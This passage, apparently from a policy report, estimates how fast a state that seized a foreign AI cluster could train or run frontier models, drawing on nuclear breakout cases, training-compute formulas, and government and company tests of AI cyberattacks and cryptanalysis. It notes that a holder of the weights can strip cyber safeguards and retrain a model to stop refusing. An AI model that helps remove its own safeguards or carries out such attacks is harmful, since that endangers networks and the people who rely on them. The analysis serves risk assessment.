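Ukraine traded the weapons for security assurances, compensation and aid. It joined the NPT in December 1994 as a country without nuclear weapons, as Sinovets and Budjeryn note, and the last warheads left in 1996. It had held the warheads for more than four years without gaining the ability to launch them. This is good evidence that locks can hold while a government is undecided, but much weaker evidence about a government that has made up its mind and will let its specialists damage a few warheads to learn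 how the locks work.

### How analysts calculate Iran's breakout time

Iran is the one country for which governments chose an interval first and then limited the equipment to match. Breakout time in this case usually means the time from a decision to break the limits to enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Leaving aside the days or weeks needed to rearrange the equipment, it is roughly

breakout time = W / C,

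where W is the enrichment work still to be done, in separative work units, and C is the number of units the centrifuges can perform in a day. A centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the uranium isotopes by weight.

One significant quantity is about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing it from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units. Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers let it enrich with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, each of which performs about 0.9 units a year. The agreement also limited Iran's stock to 300 kilograms of a uranium compound, containing about 202 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. The table shows what the same 5,060 centrifuges could do with different starting material.

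| Starting material | Work for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 5,400 units | 14 months |
| The stock allowed in 2015, then natural uranium | 4,400 units | 12 months |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 60–90 units | 5–7 days |

The second row matches the negotiators' target of one year. Before the agreement, American officials had estimated two or three months. The last row gives a range because the work depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes more than 98 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so a country with a stock at that level has almost finished.

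President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later and started enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, many of them several times as productive as the IR-1. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, the Secretary of State, said it would take one or two weeks. The added centrifuges helped shorten the time, but the table shows that the stock of enriched uranium alone would have cut it from a year to about a week.

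Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel began bombing the country on June 13, 2025. According to IAEA figures in The Mining Journal (2025), about 42 kilograms is theoretically enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock would have been enough for ten.

Iran would still have had to turn the enriched gas into metal and build the rest of the weapon. American and Israeli intelligence had access to much of the same information but gave very different estimates of how long Iran would need. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that American analysts allowed one or two weeks for the material and at least three months for a weapon that Iran could deliver. The Israeli service Mossad thought Iran could have a crude device in 15 days. Much of the gap is a matter of definition, because the American estimate was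 for a weapon Iran could launch and Mossad's was for a device that would explode.

### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's known working enrichment plants. American intelligence agencies had estimated that Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build it in three to six months. After the strikes they raised the estimate by about half a year, to between nine months and a year, according to sources quoted in the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*.

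The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, in a longer war that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The new strikes mostly hit conventional military targets, and in early May the American estimate had not changed. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of the program, said that as far as anyone knew Iran still had all of its nuclear material, probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. David Albright thought that Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work.

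No outsider knows exactly where the uranium is. An estimate by Albright's institute, reported in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), puts 265 to 287 kilograms in the tunnels at Isfahan, up to 80 at Fordo and the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they reached them. American agencies reportedly believe there is a narrow way in at Isfahan, and they are watching it.

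A small hidden plant would be enough to finish the enrichment. About 170 of Iran's newer IR-6 centrifuges, each providing roughly five separative work units a year, could turn 60 percent uranium into one bomb's worth in about a month. Iran told the IAEA in June 2025 about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. It is therefore worrying that, as of its November 2026 report, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

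As of mid-November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes of June 2025. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under American threats of further attack. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of material like Iran's enriched uranium, but it had not made one for 17 months. No public evidence shows that Iran has enriched the stock further or begun to build a weapon. If it did begin to build one, other governments might not notice on the first day, though the consultants of 1946 expected them to notice a seizure that quickly. The bombing lengthened Iran's path to a weapon, but it has probably also made one slower to detect.

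### How well outsiders judged the interval

Foreign governments have misjudged these programs in both directions. Before the 1991 war, British analysts thought Iraq was further from a bomb than it was. A postwar assessment quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the 2003 war, moved the earliest date for a bomb from 1995 to 1993, and this was before the crash program became known. By 2003, American agencies were making the opposite error, believing that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. An official American inquiry called them "almost completely wrong", and investigators who searched the country after the invasion found that Iraq was not rebuilding the program.

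The CIA told Congress in 2003 that North Korea had one or two simple weapons and had validated the designs without a nuclear test. The weak explosion in 2006 suggests that the CIA overestimated those designs. The agency had also warned that a North Korean enrichment plant might be producing material for two or more bombs a year by the middle of the decade, though American officials were later less confident about that program. But in 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a modern centrifuge hall, well beyond what he had expected.

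American intelligence judged at the time that Iraq, given a supply of highly enriched uranium, could build a crude device in six months to a year, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors with access to the sites and the scientists later estimated ten to sixteen months, which is fairly close. The analysts were working from a known stock of uranium and a fairly well-understood set of steps. They did much worse when they had to guess whether a program existed or what a government intended.

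An open seizure of an AI cluster would remove some of that guesswork, because others would know what hardware the host had taken and might know which models were on it. Iraq's engineering delays are a weaker guide to the AI case, because Iraq lost months to making rotors, explosive lenses and uranium metal, and a host with a trained model and a working cluster would have no comparable parts to make. The host might have to break a lock, as Ukraine would have had to, or persuade foreign-trained staff to stay.

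| Case | Starting stock | Planned or estimated time | Actual time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1990–91 | 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium in reactor fuel | 6 months planned; 10–16 months in inspectors' later view | Stopped after 5 months | No uranium extracted, no bomb |
| North Korea, 2002–06 | About 8,000 used fuel rods with 25–30 kg of plutonium | No published plan | About 6 months to separate the plutonium, 45 months to a test | Weak first test, then a growing arsenal |
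| Ukraine, 1991–94 | About 1,650 long-range warheads under Russian codes | 6–12 months to break the codes, by a Russian estimate | Never gained control | All warheads sent to Russia by 1996 |
| Iran, to November 2026 | 440.9 kg of uranium at up to 60 percent | Before June 2025, 1–2 weeks for material and 3–6 months for a bomb; afterward 9–12 months for a bomb | No known attempt | Plants bombed, stock unverified |

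## Measurements of how fast a seized cluster could train a frontier model

A host that seized an AI cluster with no usable model on it would still have most of its work ahead, as Iraq did in 1990. It would have to train a frontier model, one about as capable as the best in the world at the time. The number and speed of the chips set a minimum for how long this takes. The experience of companies that recently caught up with the leaders shows roughly how much longer it takes in practice.

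### The training-time formula

The minimum is

training time = total FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips fall well short of their top speed because they spend much of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

If a host seized 500,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and ran them at 40 percent utilization, the cluster would perform 2 × 10^20 useful FLOP per second. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and a run ten times larger would take about 290 days.

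The smaller of these runs is the size of the largest one with a public estimate, which trained xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI computing, estimates that run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have probably done larger runs since, but most keep the size secret. Epoch AI found that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held for the 17 months after Grok 4's release, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. The true figure may be lower, because Epoch AI also observed that the growth of training runs had slowed while companies kept building data centers.

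Clusters have grown too. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that SpaceXAI's newer site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment. An Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had overtaken it in power by November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The Memphis site still appears to have more computing capacity because its chips do more work per watt.

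| Cluster, at 40 percent utilization | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^27 FLOP (trend for late 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s (xAI's first cluster, September 2024) | 145 days | 4 years |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1.11 million H100-equivalents (Colossus 2, 2026) | 13 days | 130 days |

These times are rough. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, and utilization varies more than that. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed utilization of 15 to 35 percent for the main stage of training on a type of chip with slower memory and links than the H100. At 15 percent, Colossus 2 would need 35 days for the smaller run and almost a year for the larger one. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies higher utilization, of more than 50 percent.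 It estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 500,000 chips could supply in about 20 days, but it relied on xAI's public statements, which it warned are often vague.

A host would also have to get the whole site working on one model. Three companies use Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI installed the chips there in several batches of at least 110,000. Soldiers can evict the other users in a day, but engineers would then have to make the batches train together or use only part of the site.

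### The longest run worth doing

A host with a smaller cluster could in principle just train for longer, but beyond a certain point it would do better to wait and start later with improved methods. If a developer has to finish by a date T years away and waits s years before starting, the useful computing it gets is proportional to

(T − s) × e^(gs),

where g is the rate at which methods and hardware improve. This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI used a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in what a dollar of hardware can do. Together these make g about 1.4, so the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a range of roughly 6 to 14.

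A host under an embargo could not buy better chips, so only the improvement in algorithms would remain in the formula, and the limit would rise to about 11 months. It would rise further if the host's engineers were cut off from foreign research and improved their methods more slowly. The final run on a seized cluster should therefore seldom take longer than about a year, because a host that needed more time would probably train a smaller model.

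### Experiments and delays

The formula covers one successful run by a team that already knows what to do. Before such a run, developers test designs at small scale, prepare data, try out ideas that fail and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that 9.6 percent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went to the final runs of released models. Their estimates for two Chinese companies were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai.

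Cloud providers charge by the chip-hour, so spending is a fair measure of how long the chips were in use. If a host needed experiments in the same proportion, the 29-day run and its experiments would together take four to ten months of the cluster's time. On Colossus 2, the run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP and its experiments would take one and a half to almost four years.

The longer figures probably overstate the delay. The companies' budgets covered several released models and research for later ones, whereas a host might want only one model. A host could also copy other developers' ideas. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments than leaders, because followers can learn which ideas work from papers, rumors and rivals' products. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax fits the expectation but Z.ai doesn't. Both companies still spent far more on other research computing than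 on final training runs.

Post-training follows the main stage of training and turns a predictor of text into a system that can carry out tasks. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer rewards the successful ones. Most of the chips' time goes into generating the attempts, and Denain and Wu assumed utilization of no more than 20 percent for this stage. Skilled people also have to build the practice tasks and the programs that grade the attempts, and additional chips do little to speed up this work.

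Grok 5 shows how far a schedule can slip even when the developer has plenty of chips. In November 2025 Musk described the model as having 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. In a May 2026 stock-market filing quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The model was still unreleased on December 7, according to *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. By then Musk had disclosed that engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the company's training software from scratch.

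SpaceXAI was using only part of its computing capacity to train Grok 5. In April it was training seven models at once, and it rents much of its capacity to Anthropic, which agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for chips at both Colossus sites. A host could drop the customers and the side projects, but it would find it harder to avoid rewriting the software, especially if the departing staff had deleted it.

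### xAI's first cluster

xAI built its earlier cluster, Colossus 1, much faster, and that record comes closest to a measurement of how long a new cluster takes to produce a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that work began on April 24, 2024, in a former Electrolux building in Memphis, and that 100,000 H100s were in operation by September 2. xAI writes in *Our gigafactory of compute* that the work took 122 days, and that people it had consulted estimated 24 months.

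xAI used the cluster to train Grok 3. It finished pre-training, the main stage, early in January 2025, according to Junge, in *Some Grok 3 Launch Highlights*. It presented the model on February 17, and an early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) notes that training was still going on.

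The time from the first 100,000 chips to the launch was 168 days, or five and a half months, compared with 293 days from B Reactor's start-up to the Trinity test. The formula accounts for most of that five and a half months. In the four months to early January, 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization would have performed about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4. The remaining six weeks went to post-training and preparing the launch.

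But xAI was an AI company before it had the cluster. It had released Grok 1 in November 2023 and then Grok 2. Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times more computing than Grok 2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). When the chips arrived, xAI's engineers already had working software, data and experience from two earlier models. The five and a half months therefore indicate how fast a host with its own competent AI company could train a model. A host without one would need longer, because it would first have to assemble a team. xAI itself took 15 months to get from the release of Grok 1 to that of Grok 3.

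### Meta's rebuilding

Meta had chips, money and years of experience, but its Llama 4 models of April 2025 had fallen behind. After paying $14.3 billion for a stake in Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, Meta put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in June 2025. The unit spent nine months rebuilding Meta's methods and released its first model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026 (The Next Web, *Meta's Muse Spark is here*, 2026). Meta said the new methods matched the performance of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing (Fortune, 2026).

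Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, combines many test results into an Intelligence Index. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta's new model scored 52, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta then released an improved version every month or two over the summer. On September 2, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) reported a score of 62, behind only two Anthropic models, and announced that Meta had reached the frontier.

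Meta took about ten months from the start of the rebuilding to reach fourth place among developers, and about 15 to draw nearly level with the best, but it did not stay there. It has since released a newer model, Muse Wonder. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, the current page on the September model, lists that model at 37 points, down from 62 and below the median of 44 for comparable models. Artificial Analysis revised its index between the two scores, so the drop does not measure how far rivals moved ahead, and some of the model's lower standing may also come from the change of tests.

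| Developer | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | First 100,000 chips running | Grok 3, first on Chatbot Arena | 5½ months |
| xAI | Start of construction | The same | 10 months |
| Meta | New unit set up | Muse Spark, behind three rival developers | 10 months |
| Meta | New unit set up | Muse Spark 1.3, behind two Anthropic models | 15 months |

The comparison is biased because both companies succeeded. Developers that spend heavily on chips and never produce a competitive model attract less attention, and nobody has a full count of them.

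### Chinese developers

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months. The gap is sometimes narrower. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57 and ranked third in the world, within three points of the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

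Chinese companies have kept this close with far fewer chips. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Followers can reduce the disadvantage by copying published or rumored methods and by training on the output of better models, which is loosely called distillation. Epoch AI guessed that distillation could reduce the computing needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also pointed out that even a company that understood a rival's new model on the day it was released would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the rival would improve in the meantime.

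Seizing a cluster would remove much of a government's shortage of chips. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At 40 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 13 days, while the Horinger center would take about six months. If computing capacity is the main constraint on Chinese developers, as Epoch AI argues, a government with equally skilled developers and a cluster as large as Colossus 2 might catch up in a single training run.

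### How a host would differ from these companies

A host would start with a finished cluster, its power supply and its cooling. It would have no customers to serve, so it could use every chip for research and training. Colossus 1 has more than half an exabyte (half a million terabytes) of storage for training data and for the copies of a model that developers save during a run. Any unencrypted data and software left on such a system could spare a host months of preparation.

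On the other hand, xAI and Meta could hire anyone willing to join, buy spare parts, and call the manufacturer when something broke. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models to use in training. A host at odds with the United States would probably lose access to those models on the day of the seizure. Its foreign staff might leave, and its own engineers would take over a system that others had designed, perhaps while foreign governments were attacking it over the internet or cutting its power.

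The net effect of these differences can't be calculated. If the host had an experienced AI company and met little interference, about half a year, as with xAI, seems a reasonable estimate for training a model near the frontier. Three or four months would be possible on a larger cluster if everything went well. If the host had to build a team, Meta's 10 to 15 months would be a better estimate, though it might take longer.

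### Building a cluster instead of seizing one

The fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site is due to take 12 months. Finke used these Epoch AI figures in discussing how much notice a country should give before leaving an AI treaty. Colossus 2 took longer to reach gigawatt scale. SpaceXAI began clearing land for it in February 2025, had 278,000 H100-equivalents running by October, and reached 1.11 million in June 2026, about 15 and a half months after it started. Epoch AI estimates the cost at $35.8 billion.

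For a country that can buy the chips, a seizure therefore saves between four months and a year and a half but causes a crisis with every partner in the project. Such a country might well prefer to build its own cluster. A country barred by export controls from buying advanced chips could not build a comparable cluster in that time, so it would gain the most from a seizure.

The same building times limit how long a seized cluster stays valuable. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a cluster that was the world's largest when it was seized would have less than a third of the record capacity a year later. If the host could not add chips and took a year to train a model, its cluster would be only mid-sized by the end, and its rivals would have several larger ones.

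### Starting from open-weight models

A host could start with a downloaded open-weight model, whose weights are public, instead of training one from scratch. On August 17, 2026, Willison reported that the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point behind the much larger GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Earlier that month, the highest score was 61, for Claude Opus 5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026).

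The 27 billion parameters of Qwen 3.8 27B take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits in the memory of one H100. A host with 500,000 such chips could have hundreds of thousands of copies at work within days of getting the cluster running. Other governments could run the same model, so the host's only advantage would be having more chips. It would have no such advantage over anyone who already had a large cluster, including the companies that train frontier models.

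The host could also improve a downloaded model. Extra training on particular subjects or tasks takes much less computing than training from scratch. An open model can generate training data for another model, and no foreign company could switch it off. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, tried something similar with its R1 model. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text, each a word or part of one) are enough to distill R1, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. For a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, that is around 8 × 10^20 FLOP of training. The 500,000-chip cluster could in theory supply this in four seconds, so the speed of the work would depend almost entirely on the engineers.

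The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, where R1 scored 79.8 percent, and 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5 percent. Distillation brought the smaller model most of the way to its teacher's level but not past it. A host would need large-scale reinforcement learning or a new pre-training run to overtake the models it had downloaded, and either would still take months and a capable team.

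## Tests of what trained models can do within hours and days

A host that finds a frontier model's usable weights on a seized cluster can load the model and run many copies of it, without spending months on training. If the weights are encrypted and the keys are in another country, they don't help the host.

In 2026, government testers and AI companies recorded how long trained models took to break into computer networks and find a weakness in a cryptographic scheme. The times ranged from a few hours to a few days.

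### Loading the model

A network link carrying 50 gigabytes a second, a normal speed between servers in an AI cluster, can copy a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights in 40 seconds. Each server with a copy can send it to another, so the number of copies can double every 40 seconds. After 14 doublings, or a little over nine minutes, more than 16,000 servers would have the model. In practice, congestion slows the copying and the software that runs the model takes time to start, so minutes to hours is a safer estimate.

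If the model was serving customers on the day of the seizure, its weights are already in the chips' memory. The host then needs only the accounts that control the model.

Getting those accounts could take longer than the copying. The host needs passwords and people who understand the software, and the departing staff might refuse to hand over the passwords or help. With a few minutes' warning, they could also delete the weights, and the host would then have to train a model or download a weaker one. As with sabotage at a plutonium plant, much depends on whether the soldiers arrive before the staff can act.

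### How many agents a cluster can run

Analysts usually count agents rather than copies of a model. An agent is one continuously running session in which a model works through a task, such as writing and testing software. One loaded copy can run many agents because the chips spend much of their time fetching the model's weights from memory, and they can use each fetch for many sessions at once.

AA-AgentPerf, a test by Artificial Analysis, replays real coding sessions on a set of chips to find how many agents they can sustain at an acceptable speed. According to Nvidia, the first round has two speed targets for each agent, 20 tokens a second (about 15 words) and 60. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The hardware news site Wccftech reports that Nvidia's GB300 system supported 57.5 agents per chip, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. The GB300 system links 72 chips,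 so one system would run about 4,100 agents.

The most capable models need more hardware for each agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the supply of AI chips it projects through 2027 could run 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents. With the best models, the same chips would supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour week, so those figures correspond to 33 million to 167 million agents. The same hardware could therefore run 11 to 57 times as many agents with DeepSeek's model as with the best models. At that ratio, a GB300 chip would run one to five agents using a top model.

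The table applies these figures to the cluster sizes used for training times. It counts a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one, and assumes the ratio between the models is the same on both chips.

| Cluster | Agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro | Agents using a top model |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, all H200 chips | 700,000 | 12,000–60,000 |
| 500,000 H100-equivalents, all GB300 chips | 11.5 million | 200,000–1 million |
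| 1.11 million H100-equivalents, all GB300 chips | 25 million | 450,000–2.2 million |

The first two clusters would train a model at about the same speed, but the second could run 16 times as many agents, so a cluster's rating in H100-equivalents is a poor guide to what a host could do with a finished model. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li estimated for Epoch AI that the worldwide capacity to run agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, while worldwide computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference. Each new generation of hardware therefore makes a cluster with weights on it more valuable to seize, even if the host could never buy such chips itself.

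Together, 200,000 agents work about as many hours as 840,000 full-time employees. But Li and Bye caution that the comparison covers only hours, and that the quality of agents' work varies. Many tasks also can't be split into 200,000 parts. The number of agents mostly determines how many separate projects a host could pursue at once, and tests of single projects show how long each might take.

### Breaking into a simulated company network

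The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

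AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that the two OpenAI models, without human help, compromised the network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

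| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to go unbeaten for much longer.

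AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are closer to what a host could do than to what an ordinary customer could. A government with the weights controls the software around the model, so it can leave out any filter that checks requests. It can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

The test was easier than a real attack in other ways. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had noted earlier in the year that its ranges also lacked penalties for setting off alerts. A model that can set off alerts for 15 hours without consequences has an easier job than one facing a security team that can disconnect a machine. For the same reason, RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive skill should include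 active defenders.

The times therefore suggest how fast a model can work against a passive network, but are little help in judging its chances against an alert one. After an open seizure, other governments would presumably put their networks on alert the same day. Hospitals, local utilities and small suppliers would be less likely to have anyone monitoring theirs at night.

Cost would hardly limit a host. At $168 a run, 10,000 attempts of this kind would cost about $1.7 million, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceXAI for an hour's use of its chips. If the attempts were independent and active defenders stopped 99% of them, 100 would still succeed. But defenders who caught the first few could warn everyone else.

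### Finding flaws and exploiting them

A cyberattack often requires an attacker to find a software flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in its ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was unclear whether the model was much better in practice at finding flaws.

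A host might manage for a while by only exploiting known flaws, because many organizations are slow to install fixes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. Fixes for the flaws existed but had not yet reached users. To use flaws that nobody else knows about, a host would have to find them itself, which is the less certain skill.

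Newer models have probably gained in both. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI, gave OpenAI's models tasks on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 17 percent of the tasks rated Hard and 14 percent of those rated Easy, while GPT-6 Astra completed 39 percent and 63 percent. Neither completed any task in the top category, Elite.

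GPT-6 Astra received both AISI's perfect scores and Irregular's zero on Elite tasks, so a model that gets through a well-built company network every time can still fail against the hardest targets. The military and intelligence systems a host would want to reach are likely to be among the hardest. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI's results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by developing exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The definition does not require success against every such system.

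Public data show no sign so far that these abilities have caused widespread harm. Polls listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable rise between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is weak evidence about the effects of a seizure, because companies put safeguards on the models they sell, and a government at odds with its rivals would have little reason to attack households.

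### Attacks on cryptography

Cryptography protects messages, payments and software updates on almost every network, so a working attack on a widely used scheme would help a host far more than another break-in would. Such attacks have usually taken specialists years to find.

On July 28, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength, measured in bits. Each lost bit halves the work needed to break the scheme, so the attack reduced that work by much more than a factor of two.

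The model took about 60 hours to develop and check the attack, and used roughly $100,000 worth of computing at Anthropic's prices, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). Several copies of the model worked together. Humans mostly managed the project and checked computations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise.

Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) describes HAWK as still experimental. Nobody had deployed it, so an attacker with this result would have had nothing to break into. Candidates for a standard also fail fairly often, and researchers completely broke an earlier one in about an hour on a laptop. Schemes in wide use have survived far more scrutiny, so 60 hours is not an estimate of how long one of them would last.

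Anthropic published it together with a second result, an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) calls both results substantial advances that do not currently affect any system in use. The Cryptography Engineering blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) judges the two very different in quality.

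The HAWK work used about $1,700 of computing an hour, a thousandth of Anthropic's hourly rent to SpaceXAI. A host could therefore run around a thousand projects of that size at once on the rented chips, and probably more, because Anthropic's prices to customers presumably exceed its computing costs. Most of the projects might find nothing. A published success doesn't show how often similar attempts fail, and there may not be a thousand schemes worth attacking.

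In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. They do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public.

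The statement is harder to use as evidence about speed because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also did not name the algorithms or give the resources an attack would need. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a very large cluster could turn the weaknesses into a working attack or whether no computer could. If a very large cluster could, seizing one would provide the computing power that the attack lacked.

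The companies' plans suggest how long a defense takes. They had intended to move their systems to the newer standards over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Even two wealthy companies that know what the problem is expect to need up to seven months. If a host found a practical attack on a widely used scheme in its first week, most organizations would still be exposed long afterward.

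The host might not need to repeat the research. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but developers have to keep research records somewhere. If the seized cluster held those records in readable form, they would give the host a stockpile of findings that it could use from the first day and easily copy.

### The first week after a seizure

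A prepared host could choose its targets and train its operators before sending in any soldiers. It could practice with open-weight models, which Epoch AI estimates are six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. On the day of the seizure, it would replace the practice model with the captured one. If it got the captured model running within a day, and breaking into poorly monitored networks took about as long as in AISI's tests, its first break-ins could come on the second day.

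The same six or seven months also limit the host's lead over governments that use the weaker models. The captured model's developer would normally still have its own copy and other clusters to run it on, so it could search for the flaws the host was likely to exploit. Getting millions of machines repaired, however, takes longer than finding a flaw.

A host with usable weights could therefore have a useful offensive capability within days. It would not yet have a decisive advantage, since none of these tests included a rival that fought back, and strategists disagree about whether cyberattacks can decide a conflict.

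## Models and experiments on AI speeding up AI research

A host that only runs a captured model has little advantage over the model's developer, which normally keeps its own copy. To pull ahead, the host needs a better model. It could train one with its own engineers, which would take months, or it could use the captured model for AI research and have each improved version help build the next.

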